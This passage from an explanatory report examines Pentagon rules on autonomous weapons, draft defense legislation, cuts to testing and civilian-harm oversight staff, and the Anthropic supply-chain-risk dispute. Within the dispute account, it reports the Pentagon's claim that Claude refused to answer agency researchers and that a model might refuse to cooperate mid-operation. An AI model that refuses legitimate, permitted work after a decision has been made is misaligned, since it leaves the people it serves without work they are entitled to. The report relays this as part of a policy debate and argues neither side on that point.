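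This is much closer to what DeepSeek's answer alleged than anything in the January memo, although Bloomberg's report came out after the answer. But it is a forecast and doesn't authorize any weapon. The doctrine warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If that is accurate, current practice is stricter than the directive requires. But the Pentagon could abandon the practice without changing the directive, or narrow what it considers a critical decision. The statement is also hard to reconcile with Katrina Manson's report of two secret systems that could find and kill targets by themselves, unless the Pentagon has built the systems but not yet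 used them that way.

ChatGPT's first answer to Isackson, that doctrine mostly keeps a human in or on the loop, was therefore more accurate than DeepSeek's. It still slightly overstated the safeguard, because the directive allows the military to do without a human even if doctrine and practice keep one involved.

### What Congress could write into law

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to turn much of the directive into law. Its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to Liang. Most of the language came from a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

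The draft bill is more specific than the directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select a target. The Pentagon would also have to track failures, unintended behavior and near misses in one place. The bill would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

The records would help an investigator find out why the drone fired on the pickup, and the list of failures would provide the error counts missing from the Pentagon's budget documents. Putting the rules in a statute would also prevent the Barrier Removal Board from overriding them and Hegseth from rewriting them on his own.

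The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, even though senators had warned in May that the directive was not keeping pace with the number of weapons coming. The committee's text leaves "appropriate" as flexible as before and requires human responsibility without specifying who is responsible.

The bill could also weaken independent testing. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the bill's proposed command for autonomous systems would have its own authority over operational testing. The officers fielding a drone could then also decide whether it works.

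The House committee's version is shorter and gives the Pentagon more freedom. It would require the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. Congress had apparently not agreed on a final text by early December. If the final text omits the Senate's language, the standard will depend on what Hegseth puts in the update.

### Anthropic's two refusals

Critics also point to how the Pentagon treated Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, in a dispute with the company. In March, Human Rights Watch responded to the dispute by warning of a "dangerous slide" toward fully autonomous killing. For these critics, the dispute shows that the Pentagon won't tolerate safeguards even when a supplier offers them.

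According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. It later asked the companies to let it use their AI for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

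Anthropic objected to the weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might "prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI models were not reliable enough to run them.

On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth formally labeled the company a supply chain risk on March 3, which barred its products from defense contracts. He used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

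In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government under one of the laws. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing them. But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

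The two rulings conflict less than they seem to because they apply different laws. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals judges didn't dispute Lin's view that the law she applied requires a bad motive, or her view that Anthropic had none. They held that the law before them required only a reasonable concern about risk. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

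The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery.

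Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Varona (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that no company can promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can get it blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

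On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. By early December, the court had apparently not decided whether to rehear it, so both rulings stood.

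The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of using commercial AI in autonomous weapons, but not that it has done so. In April, the Congressional Research Service found no public sign that any leading AI model was running inside such a weapon. The dispute also left Directive 3000.09 unchanged, since Anthropic's limits were an extra safeguard in a contract.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Congress can question a defense secretary about how the country fights and voters can replace the president, but neither has much control over a company's terms of use. A limit in a contract is also easy to get around, because a rival company may be willing to sign without it.

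The episode could even make officials easier to hold responsible. Amodei publicly warned them that these models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon puts a similar model in a drone without strong new evidence that it works, and the drone kills a farmer, the officials who approved it could hardly claim the failure was unforeseeable. They also couldn't blame a supplier that had tried to forbid the use.

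### Fewer people to apply the rules

The Brennan Center and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment point out that the Pentagon cut the offices that oversee weapons testing and work to prevent civilian harm while increasing its spending on autonomous weapons. These cuts can weaken Directive 3000.09 without changing its text. This criticism is better documented than DeepSeek's.

The testing office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves test plans for major weapons and evaluates whether autonomous ones have met the directive's standards. It had 94 people until May 2025, when Hegseth ordered it reduced to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, a cut of about half. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services do run many tests of their own, but Congress created an independent office because the services also want the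 weapons.

The 2027 budget request, which sought the increase for DAWG, would also have cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The Senate's bill would make the shrunken office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected.

A smaller group handles education about responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon authorized ten positions for its Responsible AI Division in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, or over 100 for each of the three people.

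GAO also surveyed officials from ten projects, including some developing tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, the directive calls for such monitoring, so it's a bad sign that some officials didn't know whether it would happen.

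The cuts to civilian harm work affect offices that help commanders avoid killing civilians and help investigators learn from the deaths that occur. The April targeting doctrine added material on reducing civilian harm, which the Joint Staff called a "key" update. This improves the written guidance but doesn't restore the staff who would apply it, and Gallego's question about whether DAWG had any such staff was fair.

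None of this proves that an autonomous weapon has skipped a required test. A small office might concentrate on the riskiest weapons and do that job well. But the Pentagon was planning for hundreds of thousands of new systems, and each new type or major software change could add to the reviewers' work.

The Pentagon is also shortening some reviews. On September 28 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, which ExecutiveGov describes in *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless something important has changed. The memo doesn't change the rules for using the weapons, and it covers only defenses against drones, where slow approval can also lead to deaths.

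The Pentagon can make a named person answer for a decision. Each approval hurdle must have a responsible owner and a deadline, and any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. ExecutiveGov describes no matching rule for an official who approves one, although investigators would need that signature if the weapon later killed the wrong people.
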